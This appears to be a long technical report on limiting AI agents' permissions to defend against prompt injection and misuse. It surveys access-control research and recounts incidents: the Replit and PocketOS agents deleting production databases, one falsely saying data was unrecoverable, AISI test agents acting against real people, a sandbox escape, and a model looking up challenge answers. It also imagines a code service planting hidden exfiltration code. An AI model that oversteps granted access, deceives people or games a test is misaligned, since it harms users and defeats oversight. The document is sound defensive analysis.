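Every script attempted something the policies excluded, so the result is good evidence that the monitor works but tells us little about harm within the policies. Those policies let the agent read and write GitLab issues, which seems broader than the access needed to comment on one issue. ceLLMate also does not check what a comment contains, so a hijacked agent could post something false or private. It handles only one request per session, so it does not cover the programmer's follow-up about issue 745.

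### Separating trusted from untrusted parts of a page

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, object that ceLLMate does not track whether untrusted text influenced a request that it allows. Their own system uses origin labels in the browser, with website operators marking which parts of a page come from strangers and who may see the private parts. The agent sees a placeholder where a customer review or a card number would be. If it chooses to read the review, it then needs the user's approval for consequential actions on trusted sites. The researchers built 28 linked websites and tried 56 attacks, none of which succeeded, even when they let the attacker dictate everything the model produced after reading hostile text.

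Operators have to do extra work for this system too. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prismata* that people cannot annotate every website by hand, but a model that annotates pages has to read what attackers have written on them. Prismata reduces this exposure by limiting what the model sees. When the model decides whether a task needs a particular button, it sees only the task, the button's own text and the chain of page sections that contain the button, so a planted review elsewhere on the page cannot affect the decision.

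This works only if attackers' text rarely appears in such chains. In a sample of about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real websites, 1.2% was in a chain leading to something an agent could click or fill in. Prismata reads each chain from the outside in, so it can usually spot a heading such as "Reviews" and mark everything below it as untrusted before reading further. About 0.1% of the sample was in a chain with no such heading. In tests with malicious pop-ups, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%.

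Google's Chrome browser applies a coarser limit that doesn't depend on labels. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that selects the websites relevant to the user's task without exposure to any untrusted web content. The design distinguishes sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, although the first version tracked only the second group. This kind of limit would keep an agent working on issue 745 away from the user's bank website. It would not stop the agent from deleting a GitLab project, so Chrome also has a second model review each action and asks the user to confirm important ones.

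### IntentCap: which source may decide what

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) addresses the problem of mixed context. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF tells the agent to create the issue in the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools or websites wouldn't stop this, because the task requires creating an issue on GitHub. Even without an attacker, the agent could create the issue in the wrong repository if it mistook a table heading for the repository's name.

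The IntentCap system divides a grant into fields and assigns each field to one of four sources. A source can fill only the fields assigned to it.

| Source | What it may fill in | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, chosen objects, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository |
| Workflow instructions, such as a manual | The procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool descriptions | The form of a call and the scope of its credentials | The inputs for creating an issue |
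| What the agent observes while working | Data | The contents of the tables |

The user's request sets the limit of the grant, and the other sources can only narrow it. For example, a manual might restrict the agent to fewer steps than the request would allow. The other sources must not be able to add a destination or an approval, because they may come from people who have no right to give access to the user's repositories. If the agent passes part of the job to a helper, the helper's grant must be narrower still.

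A language model combines the sources into short-lived grants, which Zheng and colleagues call leases. IntentCap assumes that an attacker may completely control this model. Ordinary software labels each input by where it entered the system, with user messages as intent and tool results as observation. It also collects the user's chosen files, named destinations and explicit approvals. Before an action takes effect, a fixed checker verifies that every value in the lease comes from the source entitled to supply it. The repository's name, for instance, must match a name in the user's message, so the checker refuses if the model proposes the attacker's repository.

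This would help with issue 745. A lease for one comment expires once the agent has posted it, so the agent would start on the summary without the right to comment. Hostile text in its context might lead the model to propose access to the project's keys, but the checker would refuse because the programmer's request doesn't mention them. It would probably refuse access to a second, related issue for the same reason, and the agent would have to ask.

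Zheng and colleagues tested the checker mostly on recorded events from four existing benchmarks. It accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events and covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate set. To test whether the four-way division mattered, they treated all the sources as equally trusted. The checker then wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. In three variants that merged only two kinds of source, it wrongly accepted between 43% and 50%.

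These results support the division into sources, but they come from recorded events, which cannot adapt to the defence as an attacker could. The researchers have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a working agent, how much the checks slow it down, or what happens when an attacker targets the labelling. IntentCap also depends on the user having selected files and named destinations clearly enough for ordinary software to collect them. If a user pastes a stranger's document into a message, the prototype does not let the pasted text decide any access, which is safe but does not help with a vague request.

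### Causal gating: hiding tools until they are needed

IntentCap lets a model propose any action and then checks it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, limit which tools the model can see at each step. An agent summarising an email doesn't need a tool that sends or deletes messages, so the surrounding software hides that tool and rejects calls to it.

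Risk-aware causal gating requires each tool to have a description stating which facts must hold before it can run, which facts it establishes, how risky it is and what authorization it needs. At each step, software looks for a chain of tools that leads from the current state to the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tool or tools in that chain. It withholds a risky tool until a trusted step has supplied the authorization. To reply to a colleague, for example, the agent first finds her email, reads it and drafts an answer. The software shows the sending tool only after the recipient has been confirmed.

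The software gives each possible chain a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid risk. With λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the software prefers a safe route if it has fewer than eight extra steps. With λ = 0.5, the same tool adds 2, so the safe route must have fewer than two extra steps. The software may then choose a shorter route that needs a high-risk tool. If that tool isn't authorized, the software has to withhold it, and the agent gets stuck.

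Iyer and Suresh Babu compared causal gating with an earlier method that also shows only the next useful tools but ignores risk. They ran seven commercial and open models on 80 simulated tasks, with three versions of an injected instruction for each. Every model made the attacker's call in 25% of the trials with the earlier method, and none ever did with causal gating.

The identical results reflect the benchmark's design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. The researchers wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks, so the 25% is not an estimate of how often real agents would fail. The result confirms that withholding a tool in software prevents a model from calling it, even if it would otherwise do so.

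Causal gating requires genuine authorization. When injected text could forge that authorization, the attack rate returned to 25%. In the benchmark, the tool that reads an email can also establish that the agent may delete it. This assumes that the approval comes from verified data or from the user, which a real system would have to guarantee. Causal gating also doesn't prevent the agent from choosing a bad recipient or message once the sending tool is visible. A browser agent would need separate tools for reading and commenting to use causal gating, because hiding the tool that clicks would stop all its work.

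### When a model writes the policy

In many of these systems, a language model decides at some point what the task needs. The main objection, stated in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), is that existing methods typically rely on a model call that nobody has validated to translate ordinary language into a formal policy, so there is no guarantee that the policy is correct. If a monitor was needed because people could not trust the model, having a model write the policy seems to bring the problem back.

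Conseca, a Google system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), shows how much such a model may have to decide. For every request, a model writes a new policy with a human-readable reason for each rule, and fixed software enforces it. For a user who wants to answer urgent work emails, the model allowed messages to addresses at the user's company with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade deletion. The rule is sensible but crude, because it would block an urgent reply without that word in the subject line and allow a trivial one with it.

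Tsai and Bagdasarian answer the objection by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. That model sees the request and information that the developer trusts, such as the user's own address book, but not the contents of emails. A model that acts on web pages has to withstand attackers who can keep trying new wordings until one works. Attackers cannot craft an input to make the policy-writing model fail, so people need to trust it only to interpret the request correctly. Attackers can still leave a trap in many places and wait for an agent that happens to hold too many rights.

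The separation depends on choosing correctly what to trust. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, which an outsider might be able to influence, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an email address could contain instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that a hijacked agent might work out what the policy allows and combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. The separation can also withhold information needed to set the policy. If a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", a model that cannot read the email cannot predict which actions to allow.

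A second safeguard is to cap the permissions the model writes. Capping them at the user's own rights would not restrict a browser agent, because even an unrestricted agent can do only what the user can do while logged in. IntentCap's limit is much tighter because it covers only what the user selected or approved for the task. An employer could also set a limit for each job.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both safeguards on simulated office tasks with 15 possible permissions, giving riskier permissions more weight. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced exposure by 27.9% compared with granting every permission. Adding a model that predicted the permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%. Noyan warns that if an attacker alters the task description, the model will grant too many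 permissions, possibly all those allowed to the agent's department.

Even without an attacker, the predictions were often wrong. On 100 test tasks, a small model trained for this purpose granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 42%. Models that write complete rules can make worse mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote policies in a single attempt, 62.5% of those meant to forbid something were wrong. Of the policies that should have depended on who owned a resource, 60% lacked that condition. Such a policy can pass every check on its form and still give the wrong people access. ceLLMate's much better results suggest that having a model choose among rules written by people is safer than having it write its own, though those results came from different tests.

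Enforcing access limits is easier than deriving them from a task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) recorded the tool calls that five small models made after reading hostile text in 128 scenarios, then replayed the same calls under different access rules. With a broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action. With a list of permitted actions and resources that a person had written for each task, none did, even though the models had been misled just as often, and the system refused no permitted call. It is still difficult to produce such a list for a task that nobody has seen before.

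### The cost in failed tasks

A grant that is too narrow makes an agent fail at legitimate work. Three of the research groups measured how many ordinary tasks their agents completed with and without the limits:

| System | Tasks | Completed without limits | Completed with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 email and file tasks | 14.0 on average | 12.0 on average |
| Prismata | Web tasks on copies of real sites | 29.9% | 26.6% |
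| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 182 simulated tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 182 simulated tasks | 100% | 89% |

Conseca lost about one in seven of the tasks its agent could otherwise complete, and Prismata about one in nine. Some of Conseca's losses came from a weak agent, which ran on a model from 2024. When the policy refused steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, the agent failed to find another way. Under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks, almost the same number as under Conseca, but it could also follow instructions in a planted message to forward security emails. Conseca blocked this forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

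The 100% figure for causal gating comes from tasks whose tools had complete and correct descriptions. With SPIDES, five recent models completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, on websites whose operators had labelled everything correctly. Both systems would have less complete and accurate information on real websites.

Noyan's models erred in this direction too. In 21% of cases, the small model withheld a permission the task needed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Stricter settings granted fewer unnecessary permissions but blocked more legitimate work, and no setting met the standard Noyan had set in advance for enforcing the predictions in a company. Each missing permission either stops the task or triggers a request for the user's approval, and people approve most such requests.

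## Two incidents of access wider than the task

An agent with more access than its task needs can work normally until it uses the extra access. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. A year later, agents in a British government test took unauthorised actions against real people on the internet. In both cases, the agents used access that people had given them.

### The Replit deletion

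Replit's AI agent builds and runs applications from a user's descriptions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using the agent to build an app for its members. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a system. He told the agent about the freeze repeatedly, including eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that wiped the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

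Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he then recovered it himself. Lemkin later described the app as a demo that contained real data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

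At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, though SaaStr had not realised this. An agent allowed to try out a change could therefore also destroy live records. The only safeguard was Lemkin's instructions, which did not change the agent's access rights. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to withdraw the agent's write access to the code and the database. SaaStr says the platform offered no way to do that.

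Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. The agent needed to write to a database while building the app, but not to the one with the live records. Within days, Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, but for most apps it can read a copy that may be slightly out of date. It can therefore still investigate faults in live data, while the user makes any corrections by hand. The agent still builds apps under these limits, which is good evidence that it did not need the earlier access.

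The agent can still affect live data in two ways. If it deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. Users are poor at catching dangerous requests among many routine ones, but they have a better chance when the decisions are occasional and come with a preview. The restriction also covers only the production database that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database, the agent can do whatever the stored password allows.

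Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to an enforced freeze. To address the false claim about recovery, Replit gave the agent access to its documentation on backups, which may make the agent's advice more accurate but doesn't guarantee it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore, and no limit on database access would have prevented that.

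### An account-wide token at PocketOS

Separate databases help only if the agent has no other way to reach the live one. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. Hackread reported in *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* that the deletion happened on April 24, 2026, while the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

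The case is well documented because Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's server found the token valid and carried out the request.

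The token gave access to everything in the user's Railway account. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited further to a single environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice clear, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion and would presumably still have allowed a routine staging task. A token for the whole project might have been too broad. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's tokens differ in where they work but not in which operations they permit. A developer who wants an agent to update the live app without being able to delete its data needs a limit on operations as well.

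An auditor looking only at the agent's assigned task would also have missed this danger. The agent could read the file that contained the token, so its real access included everything the token unlocked. O'Hara's question raises this problem, that a program's present rights may let it acquire others. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have been another effective remedy.

Railway recovered the data and changed how deletion works. A person who deleted a database through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that used the older interface deleted the data immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces the same 48-hour delay for programs, and Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. The agent still has the same rights, but the worst use of them is less harmful. The delay works for deletions because the host can keep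 the data for two more days, but it would not help with a leak.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. These limits are sensible, but Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming they make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", because an agent can still misuse the tools it is given.

### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

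The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026, it gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network to compare a new version of the network with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

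In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions for other people's AI tools. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

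Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these were not the versions the public uses.

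The agents ran in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would match what a capable human attacker could do. It had not told them to leave outside people alone. AISI explains that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend. The testers were therefore relying on the models' restraint to keep their use of this very broad access within the exercise.

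AISI is cautious about explaining why that restraint failed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the correct instructions. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and the evidence is mixed. Whether they understood matters for judging the models, but a limit on network access would work even if they didn't.

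To solve the challenge as intended, the agents needed the simulated network and some tools. AISI could have installed the tools beforehand or offered them from an internal copy of a software library, without connecting the agents to the internet. A list of approved websites would have been a weaker limit. GitHub, for instance, hosts both many tools and the kind of public project that the agent attacked, so the monitor would have had to allow downloads and block posts.

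The agents could probably still have solved a correctly configured challenge under these limits. But human attackers can search the whole internet for ideas and software, so a test that confines an agent to chosen tools might make it seem less dangerous than it is. AISI thinks it can keep the realism it needs. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber tests. Testers will have to justify internet access each time, and new monitoring will be able to block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

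The misbehaviour began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring at the time did not notice unusual traffic until July 28. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour, but agents had already contacted people outside. AISI now advises evaluators to limit in advance what an agent could do beyond its task, because "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

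In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls the AISI case an "authority failure", meaning that the agents used access they already had to do things nobody intended. In another case that year, isolation itself failed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a test sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narrower permissions help little if the software that enforces them has a flaw, which is why proofs of isolation like seL4's matter.

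Testers can also grant more access than they realise. TechTarget reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an internet connection that its testers had not meant to provide. It searched GitHub for the answers to a challenge instead of solving it. AISI, by contrast, knew that its agents had internet access but misjudged what they would do with it.

### Least privilege in eleven attacks

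A few well-known incidents cannot show how often agents have too much access. Christodorescu and colleagues' survey offers a slightly broader view, with eleven case studies of attacks on AI agents and the security principles that each attack violated. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute six of the eleven at least partly to a violation of least privilege:

| Agent or attack | Access that contributed to the harm |
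|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Could search a user's private data while handling a stranger's message |
| Devin, exposed ports | Could make any local service public, including one that shared all its files |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Could read secrets and send data to any server |
| Cursor | Could read personal files outside the project |
| Claude Code | Could run a network command with any destination, without approval |
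| AI ClickFix | Could open a terminal and run a command copied from a web page |

In all six cases, the agent also followed instructions from an untrusted source. Narrower access would not have prevented that, but it could have reduced what the attacker could gain. The Cursor attack also required the developer to have turned off some or all of Cursor's approval prompts. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend limiting Cursor's agent to the folders it is working on, and restricting the command in Claude Code to trusted or approved destinations. They add that a suitable limit may depend on the user's request, so these fixes also face the difficulty of working out what access a task needs.

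Six may be an undercount. In another of the eleven cases, an attacker led Amp, a coding agent, to edit its own settings file so that it would run unauthorised commands. Christodorescu and colleagues classify this as tampering with a trusted part of the system, but they recommend preventing the agent from changing the file, which amounts to removing a right it didn't need. In another attack, OpenAI's Operator used its access to a website unrelated to the user's request, but the researchers attribute that attack to uncontrolled information flow.

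Christodorescu and colleagues chose the cases to show a variety of weaknesses, so six of eleven does not mean that excess access causes about half of all attacks. The six cases do show that the problem has affected several widely used products from different companies.

### Access in ordinary companies

Companies report similar problems with their own agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and three quarters had seen at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent connecting to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported an agent getting into data it should not have seen or starting an action that nobody had approved.

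Of the respondents, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Without a record of those actions, an organisation would struggle to tell which rights its agents use and which it could remove.

Most respondents thought it more important to restrict an AI's access than to foresee every danger. But only a quarter named explicitly defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, making it the least popular answer. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most popular. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations avoid disrupting a useful agent and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes".

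The managers reported these answers themselves, and Illumio has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey also doesn't measure excess access directly. An agent might take an unapproved action because it had more access than it needed, or because it misused access it did need. The results are better evidence that companies have neglected to define permissions than of how much unnecessary access their agents have.

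A figure from Microsoft bears more directly on excess access, though it concerns cloud systems in general rather than AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *Least-privilege access*, reports Microsoft's finding that people and programs use less than 5% of the cloud permissions granted to them. The figure is second-hand, and an unused permission isn't always unnecessary, since an administrator may need the right to restore a backup once in several years. Counting permissions also gives a harmless right the same weight as one that could delete a database. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, most cloud accounts could do far more damage than their everyday work suggests.

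Some of the excess access comes from how services define their permissions. Rijo notes that Google's advertising interface has a single scope, so a tool that only reads reports gets the same permission as one that changes bids. The role of the user who connects the tool then limits what it can do. The social network X offers separate scopes for reading and writing in its advertising tools for AI agents, so its customers can give an agent read-only access.

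In other cases, people forget to remove access after a job ends. Rijo describes an advertising agency that kept access to a former client's Google Merchant Center account, which holds a shop's product listings, for about six years. In March 2026 the agency closed its own account, and the client's account closed with it.

Usage records can help find such leftovers. Amazon's cloud service has a tool that writes an access policy from the actions a program has used. For an agent with varied tasks, however, a policy based on last month's work could block a legitimate step in a new task, and it would keep any unnecessary right the agent had used.

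## A code-writing service: harm within granted rights

A service that has only the rights it needs can still do harm with them, and a hypothetical case shows how much. The shop with the refund agent sets up a second AI service to fix faults in the code of the website it sells through. The shop keeps the code in a repository, which stores a project's files and all their past versions. The service may read this repository and write to one branch, a separate version of the code that does not affect the live site until someone merges it into the main version. The model runs on the shop's own computer, in a sandbox with no network connection and no passwords. Under these limits, neither the Replit agent nor the PocketOS agent could have deleted a database.

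### The audit

The auditor first lists what the service is allowed to do: read the repository, write to the branch and run programs inside the sandbox. Following O'Hara's question, the auditor also looks for ways the service could use these permissions to gain others. An old version of one file still contains a password that a programmer deleted last year, so the shop cancels the password. The service cannot change the rule that protects the main version.

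Next, the auditor traces everyone and everything that runs the service's output or relies on it:

| Who uses the branch | What they do with it | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Build server | Runs the shop's tests on every change | The internet and a key for publishing software |
| Reviewer | Reads the change and tries it on a laptop | Company mail and files |
| Live website, after a merge | Runs the code for every customer | Customer records and the payment company |
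| The same service, next week | Reads the code as an example for new code | The branch |

The service has almost none of the rights in the last column, but its code can run with them. The build server is the most urgent problem because the service can write new tests, and the server runs them before anyone has read them. Tests are programs, so one could send the publishing key to a stranger, even though the service itself has no network connection.

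The auditor then compares the rights the shop granted with the rights the service uses. A new service has no record of past work, so the auditor has it repair 50 old faults as a trial. The service changes files for search and checkout, but never the build scripts, which tell the build server what to run. The shop withdraws the right to change those scripts, but it has to let the service keep writing code because that is the service's job.

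Finally, the auditor asks what a model could do if it chose every line to cause harm. Inside the sandbox, it could do little more than fill the branch with nonsense, which the shop would delete. But it could also repair a search fault and, in the same change, add a few lines that copy each new order to an outside address. Once the shop merges the change, the live site runs those lines with the site's own rights. The lines could stay inactive until a chosen date, long after testing.

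The monitor still determines *A*, the set of runs it allows, but the harm *h*(*a*) now includes any harm caused by what the build server and the website do with the resulting code. Drexler's boundary argument covers the sandbox, but the code then runs outside it.

The worst-case question has some practical basis. Anthropic (2026) looked for misaligned behaviour in simulations with frontier models from six developers, and its case studies include sabotaged code. Because the search was deliberate, the results do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

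### Permission and authority

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), distinguishes two kinds of access. A program has permission to use an object if it holds a direct right to the object. It has authority over the object if it can affect it, directly or through other programs and people. In Miller's example, Alice may write to the system file that lists user accounts. Bob may not, but he may send Alice messages. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority to write to the file without having permission. An auditor can read permissions from a table of current rights, but must also know how Alice behaves to find Bob's authority.

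In the shop, the service corresponds to Bob and the live site to Alice. The service's permission to write to one branch gives it authority over customer records, because the site runs whatever code the shop merges.

Miller and Shapiro drew the distinction between permission and authority in an earlier paper, *Paradigm Regained*. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016). The older *Capability Myths Demolished* used "authority" more narrowly, to mean a program's ability to access a resource.

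Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous. The code service comes close to least permission, but its authority extends to most of the shop's business. You couldn't see this from a list of its permissions. Miller discusses a proposal to give a security officer a list of every program with permission to use a given resource. The list would omit any program that uses the resource through an intermediary, and careful programmers often create intermediaries to pass on weaker rights.

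Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the service could ever affect the customer records. Its current permissions give a quick but misleading "no". Its actual authority, which can be written *E*, depends on everything that other programs will do, and Miller regards it as intractable to calculate. The auditor can instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain *E*. The easiest, *T*, assumes that every program along a path might do anything its permissions allow. A smaller set, *B*, uses what the auditor knows about how some of those programs behave:

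*E* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *T*

If the customer records lie outside *B* or *T*, they also lie outside *E*, so the auditor can rely on a "no". If they lie inside both, the answer is only "maybe". For the code service, *T* includes the customer records, because a path leads from the branch through the main version to the live site. To exclude them from *B*, the auditor would have to know how the site behaves, which depends partly on code the service writes.

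### A number, a page of prose and a program

The form of a service's output determines how much an auditor can know about its effects. Suppose the shop runs three services with equally narrow permissions. Each reads one folder, writes to one place and has no network connection. The first returns a whole number from 0 to 200, which is how many lamps to order that week. The second returns a page of prose about sales for the manager to read. The third returns code for the website.

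| Output | What acts on it | Worst case the auditor can state |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 200 | A short ordering program | 200 lamps a week, or none |
| Page of prose | The manager | Anything the text could persuade the manager to do |
| Code | The web server | Anything a program could do with the server's rights |

When the service outputs a number, ordinary software rejects any value outside the allowed range, and the auditor can check what the ordering program does with all 201 possible values. If a lamp costs $20, the service can spend at most $4,000 a week. It could also order nothing and leave the shelves empty. These limits hold however capable or hostile the model is. Excess orders could still total $208,000 over a year, so the shop would also want to track cumulative spending. The numbers could also serve as a covert channel, but each one carries less than eight bits.

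The range gives this assurance only because the auditor knows what the ordering program does. If that program used the number to choose which of 201 prepared scripts to run, the worst case would be running the most harmful one.

Software can control who receives the prose and limit its length, but it cannot ensure that the prose is true. Villa and colleagues give the example of a model that returns a wrong sum, which harms a student who believes it. They argue that for systems with many purposes, no algorithm can define what makes an answer correct or useful. A monitor therefore cannot check for either. The worst case depends on the manager, who could cancel a profitable product because of a false report but might also notice that the figures look odd.

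Even that safeguard is absent when the output is code. A server carries out an instruction whether or not it is sensible, and may do so thousands of times a day. Villa and colleagues similarly distinguish a classifier, whose output comes from a small set of categories, from an agent, whose output is code to run in some environment.

In Miller's terms, all three services send a message to a recipient with wider rights, so a bound based only on permissions, like *T*, would include those wider rights. The auditor can find a much smaller *B* for the number, because a short program handles it in a known way. Knowledge of the manager's habits might narrow the bound for the prose a little, but it doesn't narrow the bound for the code unless the auditor also limits what the code can do when it runs.

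### Security flaws in ordinary AI-written code

A model can write harmful code without being hostile. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, an agent had to fill in the missing functions, write the missing files or rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood attacks.

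The six agents tested wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1%, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. For 252 of the tasks, no agent wrote code that was both working and secure.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature for importing uploaded files. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a fault in the handling of corrupt files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests, because the standard parsing function it had chosen lets an uploaded file specify what kind of object to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose a safer version of the function, a difference that testing only whether uploads worked would not have revealed.

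The agents did best at preventing memory errors, where the defence is usually a check in the code they are writing. They almost never prevented flaws that expose private information, because the defence depends on a policy about who should see what, which the instructions did not state. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 1.1 percentage points.

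Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with known dangers and favoured difficult ones, so their result does not show that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public repositories whose authors credited them to AI tools. Python files had the highest rate of flaws: 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. Even at that rate, if flaws occurred independently, a service that wrote 20 Python files would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one flawed file.

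People write insecure code too. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment in which Asare and colleagues put the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in situations where human programmers had introduced flaws. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the corrected version, but less consistently than a human developer would. Narrow permissions don't lower the rate of flaws, which matters more for the shop's audit than how Copilot compares with people.

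Models have also improved more slowly at writing secure code than at writing working code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study by Ilya Kabanov of four models on 200 tasks. Their code worked 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but it both worked and avoided the flaw in question only 24% to 36% of the time. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode found almost no change over a year of testing more than 100 models. By October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) was reporting slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 models in the lead. Checkmarx, which funded Kabanov's study, and Veracode both sell security testing, but the results from Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion.

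Flaws can also spread through a repository. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task was set in two versions of its project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code reduced the effect but did not remove it.

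This makes the last row of the auditor's table more important than it looks. The service can use flawed code it writes this week as an example next week, so its authority extends to code that the shop has not yet asked for.

### Restricting the code and judging it

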